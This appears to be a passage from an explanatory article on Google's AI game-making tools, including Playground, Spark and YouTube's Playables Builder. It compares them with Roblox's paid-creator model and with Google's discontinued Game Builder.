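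Roblox has a big advantage because it pays creators. Players buy a virtual currency, Robux, and spend it inside games, and creators who earn enough can exchange their share for real money. Roblox paid creators about $923 million this way in 2024. Most creators earn little or nothing, but the chance of an income gives skilled people a reason to keep improving a game for years. Playground and Spark offer publicity instead. That may be enough for someone making a joke game for friends, but a creator with a hit would have good reason to rebuild it on Roblox.

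Google would find it difficult to copy this arrangement quickly. Once games earn money, people have a reason to flood the gallery with copies and to fake plays with automated programs, and Google would have to check for both. It would also have to handle payments and refunds. By leaving payments out, Google avoids most of this work while it finds out whether people want to use the platform.

### What became of Google's earlier game makers

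In December 2025, ten months before Playground, Google's YouTube began testing a similar tool called Playables Builder, a web app built on Gemini 3. Engadget's *YouTube is letting creators make playable games with a Gemini 3 tool* (2025) called the test an open beta, but the YouTube post it quotes describes a closed beta and names four YouTube creators as the first partners. MediaPost's *YouTube Tests User Game-Building With Google's LLM* reported that these creators could upload a picture or video instead of writing a description.

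Playables Builder had a more obvious audience than Playground. A YouTube creator with a million subscribers can make a game about a running joke on the channel and have thousands of players the same day. Viewers can play without leaving the YouTube app or desktop site, according to Mobidictum's *YouTube Playables Builder introduces bite-sized games made with Gemini to YouTube*. Even without payment, the creator could benefit if the game brought people back to the channel. It is unclear whether the tool has moved beyond a limited beta or whether Google plans to combine it with Playground. For now, Google has at least three overlapping ways to make a small game from a description, including Pillowfort.

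Project Genie seems to have continued as a separate tool. Mobilegamer.biz still described it in the present tense in October, and nothing suggests that Playground replaced it.

An earlier tool, Game Builder, from Google's workshop for experimental projects, Area 120, made much the same promise as Spark. Olson (2019), in *Create 3D games with friends, no experience required*, introduced it as a free prototype in which several people could build a game together while others played it. Users dragged cards to set behavior such as how a character moves, and those who could program could write their own cards in JavaScript. They could choose art from thousands of models in Poly, Google's online library of 3D objects.

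Spark's trailer shows many of the same ideas as Game Builder, including two creators editing together and ready-made art. The main difference is that Spark works out the rules for the user. To make a drone chase the player, a Game Builder user had to find and combine the right cards, while a Spark user can ask for this in a sentence. Many beginners probably gave up at the step Spark removes, so what happened to Game Builder is only weak evidence about how Spark will do.

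Google did not turn Game Builder into a lasting product. It released the source code, and later archived the code and stopped maintaining it. In June 2021 Google closed Poly, which supplied Game Builder's models, and in January 2023 it cut most of Area 120. The same month it shut down Stadia, its game-streaming service, a little over three years after launch.

Google has more reason to persist this time, because Playground promotes the AI models and subscriptions at the centre of its business, whereas Game Builder promoted neither. Still, Google's record suggests that Playground could close. Spark's users are somewhat better protected because they can also publish on Unity Play, which doesn't depend on Playground.
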